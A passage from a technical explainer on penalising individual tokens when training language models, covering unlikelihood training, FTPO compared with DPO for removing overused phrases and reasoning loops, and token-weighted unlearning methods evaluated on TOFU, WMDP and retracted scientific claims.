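*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) emphasises this second possibility and argues that negative feedback speeds up an irreversible loss of variety. In its formula, an alternative token's logit rises in proportion to the probability of the error times the alternative's own probability, so a rare error has little effect on average. In 100 samples from the original "Billy" distribution, "spaceship" would appear about once and "bed" about 70 times. Sampling from the model therefore has an advantage over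 off-policy DPO, which can penalise a rare response in every epoch. But a long sampled answer will include some unlikely tokens, and each of them can still cause squeezing when it receives a large penalty.

Agents that use tools face a similar problem. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses models that alternate between writing text and reading search results. GRPO trains on the model's own actions and uses the search results only as context. In this analysis, correct actions gain less probability, or lose some, when the wrong ones are very unlikely or have similar embeddings to the correct ones. DPO has the same two risk factors. The result concerns the probabilities of given actions, so it doesn't by itself show that agents complete fewer tasks.

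A developer can test whether penalties are causing a problem in a training run by repeating a short part of the run without them, as Deng and colleagues did. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines the opposite variant, GRPO-N, which trains only on answers that scored below their group's average. Comparing the generated answers and likelihoods from both variants with those from ordinary GRPO would show whether the penalties help the model avoid mistakes or mainly suppress reasoning that also appears in its correct answers.

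## Penalising one token instead of a whole response

Penalising a whole response also penalises the parts that had nothing wrong with them. When the problem is one word or phrase, a developer can instead train the model against only the token where it begins. This doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model's writing will stay the same.

### Unlikelihood training

Language models of the late 2010s often got stuck in loops when they continued a text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, show one that lists the languages in a song and then writes "Portuguese" over and over. Their remedy adds a penalty to ordinary training. For an unwanted token r it is

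$$L_{UL}=-\ln(1-p_r)$$

and its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L_{UL}}{\partial z_r}=p_r,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{UL}}{\partial z_i}=-\frac{p_r\,p_i}{1-p_r}\quad (i\ne r)$$

A step of size η therefore lowers the unwanted token's logit by ηp_r. Minimising ln p_r directly, as in the previous section, lowers the same logit by η(1 − p_r). The two reductions are equal when the token's probability is 0.50. As the token becomes rarer, the unlikelihood reduction shrinks towards zero and the direct one grows towards η. At a probability of 0.01, they are 0.01η and 0.99η.

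Each unlikelihood derivative is the direct one multiplied by p_r/(1 − p_r), so the direction is the same in both cases. The squeezing effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller in the earlier example, where "spaceship" had a probability of 0.01. Penalising "spaceship" directly raised the probability of "bed" from 0.70 to 0.803, while an unlikelihood step of the same size raises it to 0.701.

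In unlikelihood training, Welleck and colleagues treated every word in the preceding text as unwanted, except the word that actually came next. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages with greedy decoding. After ordinary training, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Unlikelihood training reduced this to 28.3%.

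It also raised *perplexity* (e to the power of the average negative log-probability per token) from 25.64 to 26.91, which means the model gave each token of real articles about 5% less probability on average. Human raters preferred its continuations in 17 of 30 comparisons, which is no evidence of an improvement.

This penalty applies only to prefixes from the training articles, but the loops occur in text that the model writes itself. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the model writes continuations and training penalises tokens that belong to repeated sequences. After 1,500 updates, half of which used this second penalty, repetition had fallen to 5.8% and perplexity was 26.72. Raters preferred this model to the original in 41 of 50 comparisons.

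Precise targeting explains only part of the gain. On a separate set of articles, applying the second stage alone to the ordinary model cut repetition from 42.9% to 13.0%. Penalising a random tenth of the generated tokens instead cut it to 25.3%, perhaps because a random token in repetitive text is often part of a repeat.

Whether unlikelihood training seems to worsen perplexity also depends on the comparison. Applying the second stage to GPT-2 reduced repetition from 50.6% to 4.2% and improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20.75 to 18.49, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles lowered it to 15.82. Some of that difference arises because only half of the unlikelihood run's updates were ordinary training.

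*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the loss to chatbots that copied their context, overused common words or contradicted themselves.

### How FTPO builds a training example

Unlikelihood training doesn't specify what should replace the unwanted token. Final token preference optimization (FTPO), which Paech and colleagues published in October 2025, supplies a set of replacements and stops pushing once they are far enough ahead. The examples come from the Antislop sampler, which deletes a banned phrase and draws again:

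1. The model writes a story, and the sampler finds a banned phrase in it.
2. The software cuts the text just before the phrase, leaving the prompt and, for example, "Once upon a time, Princess".
3. The phrase's first token, here "Elara", becomes the *rejected* token.
4. Other tokens that were reasonably likely at that point, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", become the *chosen* tokens. The published settings discard examples with fewer than four.
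5. The software thins out examples of the most common offenders, which would otherwise dominate the training data.

Penalising the first token of a longer phrase during training has the same problem as banning that token, a problem the sampler avoids. The training example for "voice barely above a whisper" rejects "voice". If "voice" would have led to something harmless half of the time after that prefix, training suppresses those harmless continuations too.

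### The three parts of the loss

Let z be a logit in the model under training and z^ref the same logit in the original model. The *preference term* compares each chosen token c with the rejected token r:

$$L_{pref}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,\ln\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad \Delta_c=z_c-z_r$$

The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, clipped to between 0 and 1. The default margin m is 2, so the push for a chosen token ends when that token is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one.

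The *target term* limits how far the chosen and rejected tokens, together called T, can move:

$$L_{target}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\left(|z_j-z_j^{ref}|-\tau,\;0\right)^2$$

With the default τ of 0.5, movements of up to half a logit are free. The *non-target term* covers all the remaining tokens N, with no free movement:

$$L_{nontarget}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\left(z_j-z_j^{ref}\right)^2$$

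The total loss is the preference term plus 0.05 times the target term and 0.4 times the non-target term.

The weights w_c mainly redirect the push towards the chosen tokens that are furthest behind, because the weights also appear in the denominator. Paech and colleagues describe them as a smooth taper, but if all the chosen tokens are equally far behind, the push stays at half strength or more until they reach the margin, and then stops.

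DPO has no such cut-off. Suppose "Elara" starts twelve times as likely as each alternative. FTPO stops once it has changed the gap between them by about 4.5 logits. At that point, DPO with β = 0.1 still pushes with 78% of its initial strength.

### Fixed logits, changed probabilities

Paech and colleagues penalise changes in logits rather than KL divergence because KL divergence depends on probabilities. When the chosen and rejected logits change a lot, every other token's probability changes too, so a KL penalty would make training adjust logits unrelated to the edit.

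For KL divergence averaged over the original distribution, the derivative with respect to a token's logit is its new probability minus its old one. This is generally not zero for unrelated tokens, even if their logits have not moved, because their probabilities shift when another token's logit changes. The text a reader sees depends on those probabilities.

In this example, "Elara" has a probability of 0.60, four alternatives have 0.05 each, and all other tokens have 0.20 in total. The table shows three ways to reach FTPO's margin exactly without changing any non-target logit.

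| | Before | Only "Elara" lowered | Both moved | Only the alternatives raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "Elara" | | −4.48 | −3.29 | 0 |
| Change in each alternative's logit | | 0 | +1.20 | +4.48 |
| Probability of "Elara" | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| The four alternatives together | 0.20 | 0.492 | 0.749 | 0.957 |
| All other tokens together | 0.20 | 0.492 | 0.226 | 0.011 |

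In all three cases, the preference and non-target terms are zero, and the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. But a name with an original probability of 0.08 could end up at 0.197, 0.090 or 0.004. Only the target term distinguishes these outcomes, and it is smallest for 0.090.

The non-target term also has two weaknesses that a KL penalty lacks. It penalises subtracting 3 from every logit as a large deviation, even though this leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It also penalises a change to any single token's logit very weakly, because it averages over the vocabulary. With 100,000 non-target tokens, raising one token's logit by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20 but adds only about 0.00004 to the loss. In practice, one logit rarely moves alone, because training changes layers that affect all of them.

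A KL divergence computed only among the non-target tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, would avoid the unwanted pressure and still give likely tokens more protection. In their published ablations, Paech and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, but they varied the margin and the target term. Those runs used gemma-3-12b and aimed for the chosen tokens to win in 95% of examples.

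| Setting | Writing quality | Banned phrases removed | Chosen logits | Rejected logits | All other logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 67.80 | 0% | | | |
| Default | 67.89 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 19.57 | 98.2% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No target term | 39.65 | 94.5% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Target term eight times as strong | 69.68 | 55.9% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

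Without the target term, the chosen logits rose by only 0.26 relative to the rest of the vocabulary, compared with 1.49 by default. This result resembles the column in which only the logit for "Elara" changes and much of the probability it loses goes to unrelated tokens.

The run with a margin of 16 is more worrying because the model collapsed into repeating single words even though the other logits had moved by only 0.35 on average, hardly more than in the successful run. A developer who monitored only that average would have missed the collapse.

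All three terms apply only at the cut. After the model writes "Nadia", the story continues from a changed prefix on which the loss is never computed, and no term compares the old and new models on tax questions or code. Any protection against changes in these other outputs is indirect. In the main experiments, Paech and colleagues trained only the last five layers and the output layer, and stopped when the chosen tokens won in 85% of examples.

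### FTPO against DPO

Paech and colleagues also trained gemma-3-12b with DPO on the same final-token pairs, using β = 0.1 and one chosen token per example. Lexical diversity is relative to the unedited model.

| | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
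| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

FTPO removed more of the phrases than DPO and kept writing quality within 1% of the original or slightly above it. Paech and colleagues write that DPO lost 6 to 15 points of quality, but their table lists losses of 4.8, 9.6 and 13.2. The largest gap is in the long stories, where repetition can build up over more text.

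With 2,000 patterns, FTPO lowered scores by 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 on long stories, but the MMLU drop disappeared with 8,000 patterns. DPO's MMLU drop also shrank as the list grew, so the cause may be the training data or the length of training rather than either loss function.

DPO most likely performed poorly because it has no cut-off. FTPO also collapsed when its margin was too large, even with the non-target term in place. DPO's pushes on all other logits are a less likely cause, because they cancel when the chosen and rejected tokens share a prefix, as they do here (see the previous section).

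How much DPO damages the writing therefore depends heavily on its settings. In a test with 1,000 patterns, the damage began once the chosen tokens were more probable than the rejected ones in over 40% of examples, and the main comparison trained DPO to 85%. With β raised to 1.0, DPO lost less than 1% in quality and removed 74.7% of the phrases, while FTPO removed 94.4%. These results suggest that a cautious DPO run can avoid ruining the prose but leaves more of the phrases in place than FTPO does.

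The other models had no DPO run for comparison. FTPO training on a list of 1,000 patterns made those patterns 89.5% less frequent in the output of Mistral-Small-3.2. The model's writing scores rose slightly, while its MMLU score fell by 0.1 points and its GSM8K score by 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B was more prone to repetition after training, so Paech and colleagues changed only its output layer, which made the patterns 66.4% less frequent.

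Paech and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2026. However, language models produced the two writing scores, and the researchers ask others to repeat those ratings with people.

### Later tests, mostly on loops

In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* applied FTPO to reasoning models that repeat a passage until they run out of space. The rejected token is the first token of the first repeat. Training reduced the share of answers that looped from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Paech wrote the article, so these results aren't an independent replication.

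The token that most often started a loop was "the", followed by words such as "So" and "Wait". Suppressing these too strongly made the models reason worse. Liquid AI usually stopped training when the chosen tokens were more probable than the penalised one in just 35% of examples, since longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even after a good first round, other tokens could start loops elsewhere, which a loss confined to one position can't prevent.

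Penalising whole responses can also reduce looping. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that ordinary DPO reduced looping from 14.98% to 4.32% in a smaller model, and reinforcement learning with a repetition penalty then reduced it to 0.36%. The models and prompts differ, so these figures don't show which method is better.

The most informative outside test comes from a hobbyist-scale project, *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*. Quazim0t0 trained a model with only 86 million parameters and varied the weight on the term that holds the other logits in place. The project's table also gives a score for how well the model reuses relevant context.

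| Training | Outputs with loops | Reuse of context | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.076 | |
| FTPO, weight 3.0 | 52% | 0.075 | −0.1% |
| FTPO, weight 1.0 | 24% | 0.010 | +5.8% |
| FTPO, weight 0.4 | 10% | 0.000 | +15.4% |
| FTPO with examples of context reuse | 20% | 0.074 | +4.1% |

The weight of 0.4, Paech and colleagues' nominal default, removed most of the loops but destroyed the model's ability to reuse context, perhaps because loops and legitimate references to an earlier passage both involve repeating earlier text. In the last row, Quazim0t0 added prefixes where repetition was correct and trained the model to keep the right token ranked as most probable. That restored the score, but the same settings worked badly on a second model. An 86-million-parameter model may have less room than a large one to separate the two behaviours. The loop figures are based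 on 90 outputs per setting.

A larger test had better results. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, jiguack used FTPO on Qwen3.5-9B and measured accuracy on 153 competition-style maths problems that weren't used to produce training examples. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.9%. Looping stopped on 46 problems and started on 10. jiguack had withdrawn earlier results after finding that 70 of the 100 test problems had also supplied training data. jiguack also reports that two identical training runs differed by 6 points, which is less than half the gain. None of these projects repeats the comparison with DPO on overused phrases.

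### When no single token is to blame

FTPO can only be used when a fault has an identifiable starting point. A condescending answer has none, so other methods start from pairs of whole responses and try to work out which tokens to penalise. *TD-DPO* (2026) divides much of this work into methods that weight tokens and methods that select a few of them. It also describes methods that use richer feedback than a simple preference.

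*GAW-PO* (October 2026) gives each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the DPO penalty unchanged, and lower weights reduce it for tokens whose penalty would probably interfere with preferred behaviour. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler rule, leaving very common tokens out of the DPO score on the grounds that they dominate the gradients and entangle the two responses. It reports better benchmark results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

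*TAB-PO* (2026) instead protects essential tokens in the preferred response that are at risk of losing probability during training. It is designed for structured outputs, where one wrong label can spoil the result.

*TokenRatio* (2026) turns the judgement about two responses into a preference at every step. Once the responses diverge, their prefixes differ, so most of these comparisons are between tokens in different contexts. FTPO compares tokens that follow the same prefix, which makes it clear what each chosen token is supposed to replace.

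## Unlearning a body of text without damaging the rest

FTPO starts from a list of unwanted phrases and the places where they begin. A developer asked to remove a patient's records, or a novel it had no licence to use, has only the text itself, called the *forget set*, and wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on that text. A second collection, the *retain set*, represents everything that should stay the same.

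The exact solution is to retrain the model without the forget set, but doing this for every request takes too much compute. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights to try to match what retraining would have produced. A model that has never seen a biography can still guess some of its words, so an unlearned model should guess them about as well, rather than give them zero probability.

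TOFU, a widely used benchmark, makes it practical to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can produce the retrained model by repeating only the fine-tuning, leaving out the authors to be forgotten. In the 10% version, the forget set contains 400 question-answer pairs about 20 authors.

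### Gradient ascent and its missing brake

The basic method combines two losses:

$$L=L_{retain}+\lambda L_{forget},\qquad L_{forget}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here x is a question from the forget set, y is its answer of n tokens, L_retain is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. Ordinary training minimises the negative of the sum on the right. Minimising the sum itself therefore raises the ordinary loss on the answer, which is why researchers call the method *gradient ascent*.

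The logarithm of a probability has no minimum, so the forget loss can keep falling. Halving a token's probability lowers the loss by 0.693, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from two in a million to one in a million. Only the retain loss and the developer's decision to stop training limit the damage.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a brake. Let p_0 be the original model's probability for the whole answer and p_θ the current one. The loss is

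$$L_{NPO}=\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Its derivative with respect to ln p_θ is

$$w=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

The same derivative is always 1 for gradient ascent, but for NPO it starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows how far a single step of each method lowers the logit of a one-token answer, as a share of the step size. The answer starts at a probability of 0.90, and β is 0.5.

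| Current probability of the answer | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest when the answer's probability is already close to zero, whereas NPO's push weakens as that probability falls. It weakens sooner on longer answers because w depends on the probability of the whole answer. If each of 20 tokens becomes 20% less likely, the answer's probability falls to about 1% of its original value, and w falls to 0.19.

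Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, use a loss with an actual stopping point. For each token it is

$$\ell=p^{\beta}\ln p$$

This loss is lowest at p = e^(−1/β). With β = 0.5, training lowers a token's probability to about 0.135 and would raise it if it fell below that. None of these losses specifies which token should replace the unlearned one, so the squeezing effect still influences which tokens gain probability.

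### Choosing which words to penalise

One of the TOFU questions asks what Carmen Montenegro's parents did for a living. According to the answer, her mother "worked as a Waiter/Waitress" and her father "was an Optometrist". Unlearning only has to remove the two job titles, but gradient ascent also penalises the ordinary words around them, such as "her" and "worked as a". The model uses those words in many other texts, and it can get worse at writing them because they depend on the same weights.

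Token-weighted methods multiply each term of the forget loss by a weight:

$$L_{forget}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to set the weights. Rules based on confidence use p, the model's probability for the token in the text. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) uses p^α, with α between 5 and 7, which gives the most weight to tokens with high probability. Another rule uses 1 − p, so it favours those with low probability. Rules based on part of speech use a grammar program to penalise only the nouns in the answer, or only the named entities. They also select words that repeat the question, such as "author" or the author's own name.

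Koh and colleagues propose using entropy instead. If H_i is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at position i, the weight is

$$\omega_i=\frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

In one illustration, a model may give "Carmen" and "the" similar probabilities, even though many other names could replace "Carmen" and few words could plausibly replace "the". The token's probability can't distinguish these cases, but the entropy of the distribution can. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats when one other token has the remaining half, and 6.45 nats when that half is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000.

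Suppose the tokens in "The author is named Carmen" have entropies of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 3.0. The weights are then 0.25, 0.5, 0.125, 0.375 and 3.75. They add up to 5, as they would if every token had a weight of 1, but three-quarters of the total falls on the name.

Entropy is a useful but imperfect guide to which tokens are important. Koh and colleagues used existing annotations of the important words in TOFU answers to measure how often a rule gives an important token a higher weight than an unimportant one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best rule based on confidence scored 0.66, and entropy beat every alternative by at least 0.06. When they had a model mark the important words instead, the score for entropy fell to 0.58. Entropy can miss important tokens in a thoroughly memorised fact because the model has little uncertainty about them.

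### How close entropy weighting comes to retraining

Koh and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 3.2-1B with the 10% forget set. The first column of results gives the average probability of the important answer tokens. The second gives the p-value of TOFU's main forgetting test, which compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to true and false answers. A value above 0.05 means the test finds no significant difference between the two models. The last column gives the drop in utility, a combined score for questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

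| | Probability of answer tokens | p-value against the retrained model | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | Below 10^(−20) | |
| Retrained | 0.415 | | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.002 | 4.3% |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.094 | 6.6% |
| WGA | 0.422 | 0.005 | 5.4% |
| Nouns only | 0.539 | 0.002 | 3.5% |
| Named entities only | 0.647 | 10^(−8) | 3.9% |
| Entropy weights | 0.415 | 0.32 | 3.5% |

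Teacher forcing makes later tokens easier to guess, which helps explain why the retrained model scores 0.415 on facts it never saw. Retraining lowers utility by 1.1%, so an unlearned model doesn't have to match the original model's utility exactly.

Entropy weighting matches the retrained model's average to three decimal places and has the smallest utility loss in this test. However, two models can both average 0.415 while favouring different tokens, so the match doesn't show that their predictions are the same. The match also depends on when training ends, because entropy weights direct the updates but don't stop them. Koh and colleagues chose λ for every method by looking at the benchmark results (0.10 for gradient ascent and 200 for NPO), but for entropy weighting they also tuned a temperature.

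Entropy weighting has a smaller advantage in other settings. With a 1% forget set, it lost 7.2% of utility, while WGA reached the same forgetting score and lost 3.5%. On the larger Llama 2-7B with the 10% set, entropy weighting failed the forgetting test, with a p-value of 0.01. NPO passed but lost 6.3% of utility, compared with 1.8% for entropy weighting.

Passing the test on the 1% set is weak evidence that an unlearning method works, because the set has only 40 questions. Even before any unlearning, Llama 3.2-3B failed the test only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.014.

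Both forgetting measures score fixed answers, so they can't detect the effects of a changed prefix. The utility score combines teacher-forced measures with the overlap between generated and reference answers, so a drop in utility could come from shared weights alone or from shared weights and changed prefixes together.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that weighting only changes terms in the training loss, while a small change to an early token can redirect the whole generation. They consider it infeasible to analyse every possible path and don't measure the effect. Sampling answers from the original, retrained and unlearned models would at least give an estimate of how often the effect matters.

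### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Facts about invented authors are easy to isolate because nothing else depends on them. WMDP uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security to test whether a method can remove knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computer systems. This knowledge is harder to isolate because it overlaps with ordinary science and programming.

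Koh and colleagues tested unlearning of biology and computer security on StableLM Zephyr 3B. To compare methods at a similar loss of general knowledge, they selected a version of the model from each method that scored about 35% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The original model scored 45%.

| | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.0% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
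| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
| NPO | 37.3% | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| Named entities only | 36.5% | 28.6% | 35.1% |
| Entropy weights | 36.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Entropy weighting removed 59% of the model's accuracy above that level on the biology questions and 49% on MMLU. This is poor selectivity, even allowing for the few MMLU questions on related subjects. Penalising only named entities did at least as well here, although it was among the worst methods in the TOFU test.

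MMLU questions supply all the text except the answer, so a changed prefix can't explain the lower scores. Shared weights are the likely cause. The comparison doesn't show whether these models still write coherent text.

### Learned weights, and why labels are not enough

Yüce and colleagues define an important token by what it costs to suppress. Let R(θ) be the total loss on the retain set with weights θ, R* its lowest possible value, and ℓ_i the forget loss on token i. The *retain conflict* of that token is

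$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\left[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_i(\theta)-\ell^{min}\right]$$

where ℓ^min is the lowest value the forget loss can take. If κ_i is small, some set of weights suppresses the token and still performs well on the retain set. If it is large, suppressing the token damages other text. The definition only makes sense for a loss with a minimum, which rules out gradient ascent. It also depends on the retain set, since a word that is useful only in other kinds of text will look safe to suppress.

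Computing κ_i directly would require a separate optimisation for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead train a small scorer alongside the model:

1. The scorer reads the hidden embedding at each token and gives the token a weight between 0 and 1. All weights start at 0.5.
2. With the weights fixed, training updates the language model on the forget and retain losses.
3. With the language model fixed, training updates the scorer. Extra terms push each weight towards 0 or 1 and keep the average near a chosen budget.
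4. Training alternates between the two kinds of update.

To evaluate unlearning, they ask the model about each forgotten fact in several wordings, let it answer freely, and have GPT-5.4-mini score the answers. The forgetting score is the percentage by which unlearning reduces what the most revealing wording draws out. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the 10% forget set, including a version with human-checkable correct labels for the important tokens.

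| Choice of tokens | Loss | Forgetting | Loss on retained questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weights | Gradient ascent | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| No selection (WGA) | With a minimum | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Learned weights | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Learned weights | With a minimum, adjusted for the weights | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
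| Correct labels | With a minimum | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

Gradient ascent did poorly even with correct labels, while changing the loss more than doubled the difference. These results suggest that limiting how far the unlearning goes matters at least as much as identifying the right words, which is the focus of much of the work on token weighting.

Entropy weighting looks much worse here than in Koh and colleagues' own test. The two groups tuned it separately, and answers to reworded questions can reveal facts that the probability of one fixed answer does not. The tests also have different targets. Yüce and colleagues measure the reduction from the original model's score, so 100 is the right target only if a retrained model would get every question wrong.

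Free generation also showed damage that a multiple-choice test did not. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the existing method JensUn had the highest forgetting score, 98.0, and lowered the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, only from 66.6% to 65.3%. But the resulting model's text was highly repetitive, and its answers won only 11% of comparisons with the original model's. The learned weights scored 95.2 for forgetting and won 58% of comparisons. These comparisons can detect side effects, but they can't separate those caused by shared weights from those caused by changed prefixes.

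Removing real people did more damage than removing invented ones. When Yüce and colleagues used their method to make Phi-3-Mini forget ten public figures, the model lost 22.7% of its score on retained questions. The Llama model lost 3.5% when it forgot invented people from the TOFU benchmark. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

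### Masking the question

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, look for tokens that depend on the subject of the question. They hide all the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes:

$$\Delta_i=\left|\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\ln p(y_i\mid \tilde{x},y_{<i})\right|$$

Here x̃ is the question without its nouns. If the question no longer mentions Carmen Montenegro or professions, "Optometrist" should become much less likely, while the probability of "was an" should hardly change. The final score combines this measure with entropy, after rescaling both, using weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The entropy term helps with facts the model has only weakly learned, and masking helps with facts it has memorised so well that their entropy is low. By default, training penalises the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each answer.

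Masking probably has a weakness too. An answer often repeats a name from the question, and masking the name in the question makes the repetition harder to predict. The method may then penalise the repeated name even though it adds no information.

On WMDP, Wu and Zhou added their token selection to NPO and tested it on Qwen-3-8B. Ordinary NPO lowered MMLU accuracy from 66.3% to 57.1%, while the selective version lowered it to 61.6%. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 75.9% to 42.6% with ordinary NPO and to 40.8% with selection. Selection therefore avoided about half the damage to general knowledge without reducing forgetting. The smaller total penalty from penalising fewer tokens wouldn't by itself explain why forgetting improved.

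Wu and Zhou also used MT-Bench, which has models answer open-ended questions over two turns and rates the responses out of 10. The original model scored 8.02, ordinary NPO 7.16 and the selective version 7.43. Because the models write freely in response to unrelated prompts, the test can detect damage that grows as a model writes, but a single rating doesn't show whether the damage arose that way. They didn't test whether clever questioning or a little further training would bring the hazardous knowledge back.

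### Blocking retrieval instead of words

A name can be private in one context and harmless in another, so *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) targets *attention* instead of penalising output tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. A model has many attention heads, some of which mostly use nearby tokens, while others use tokens much further back.

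The method selects positions where the model seems to be preparing its next piece of content, and earlier sensitive tokens that the long-range heads repeatedly attend to. Training then reduces attention from these positions to the sensitive tokens. Other loss terms preserve short-range attention and performance on the retain set. Attention can't fall below zero, so the forget loss can't decrease without limit.

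Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on the biology and computer security questions in WMDP fell from 58.6% to 27.7%, which is close to chance. Its accuracy also fell from 68.2% to 62.8% on MMLU and from 67.8% to 58.8% on GSM8K, a school maths test.

Chen and colleagues' additional experiments help to locate the damage:

| | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Original model with the selected attention links removed | 36.4% | 67.6% |
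| Fully trained model | 27.7% | 62.8% |
| Fully trained model with the original links restored | 47.2% | 63.4% |
| Trained without the loss that suppresses the links | 47.8% | 63.2% |

Removing the selected links from the original model lowered MMLU by only 0.6 points, and restoring them after training recovered only 0.5 of the 5.3 points lost. Training without the suppression loss lowered MMLU almost as much as the full method did. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the rest of the training, which was supposed to protect the model. A developer who sees a drop after unlearning should run the retain training alone before attributing the drop to the forget loss.

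These effects come from shared weights, since both models read the same text in MMLU. Chen and colleagues also evaluated free generation, where GPT-4o rated the WMDP model's fluency at 3.34 out of 5, down from 3.74. In a separate test on Harry Potter text, a standard measure of overlap between generated and original passages fell from 85.1 to 9.5. Low overlap shows that a model no longer recites the text, but it may still reveal the same facts in other words, so the later section on checking edits includes an audit of another Harry Potter model.

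### Forgetting a claim or forgetting a question

Developers sometimes want unlearning to affect more than the training examples. If a scientific paper turns out to be wrong, the model should stop repeating its claim however a user phrases the question. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this with two forget sets that contain different questions about the same claims. They trained on one set and measured exact-match accuracy on both. The table includes two methods, each with a retain loss.

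| Model, method and subject | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient ascent, computer science | 94.2% to 58.2% | 89.2% to 88.2% | 58.8% to 56.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient ascent, medicine | 78.6% to 35.8% | 66.0% to 61.1% | 58.8% to 57.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO, computer science | 93.7% to 70.3% | 77.6% to 86.4% | 64.7% to 63.4% |
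| Llama-3-8B, NPO, medicine | 71.9% to 26.7% | 56.5% to 15.4% | 64.8% to 47.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO, retracted papers | 84.6% to 33.1% | 76.2% to 12.8% | 64.8% to 51.1% |

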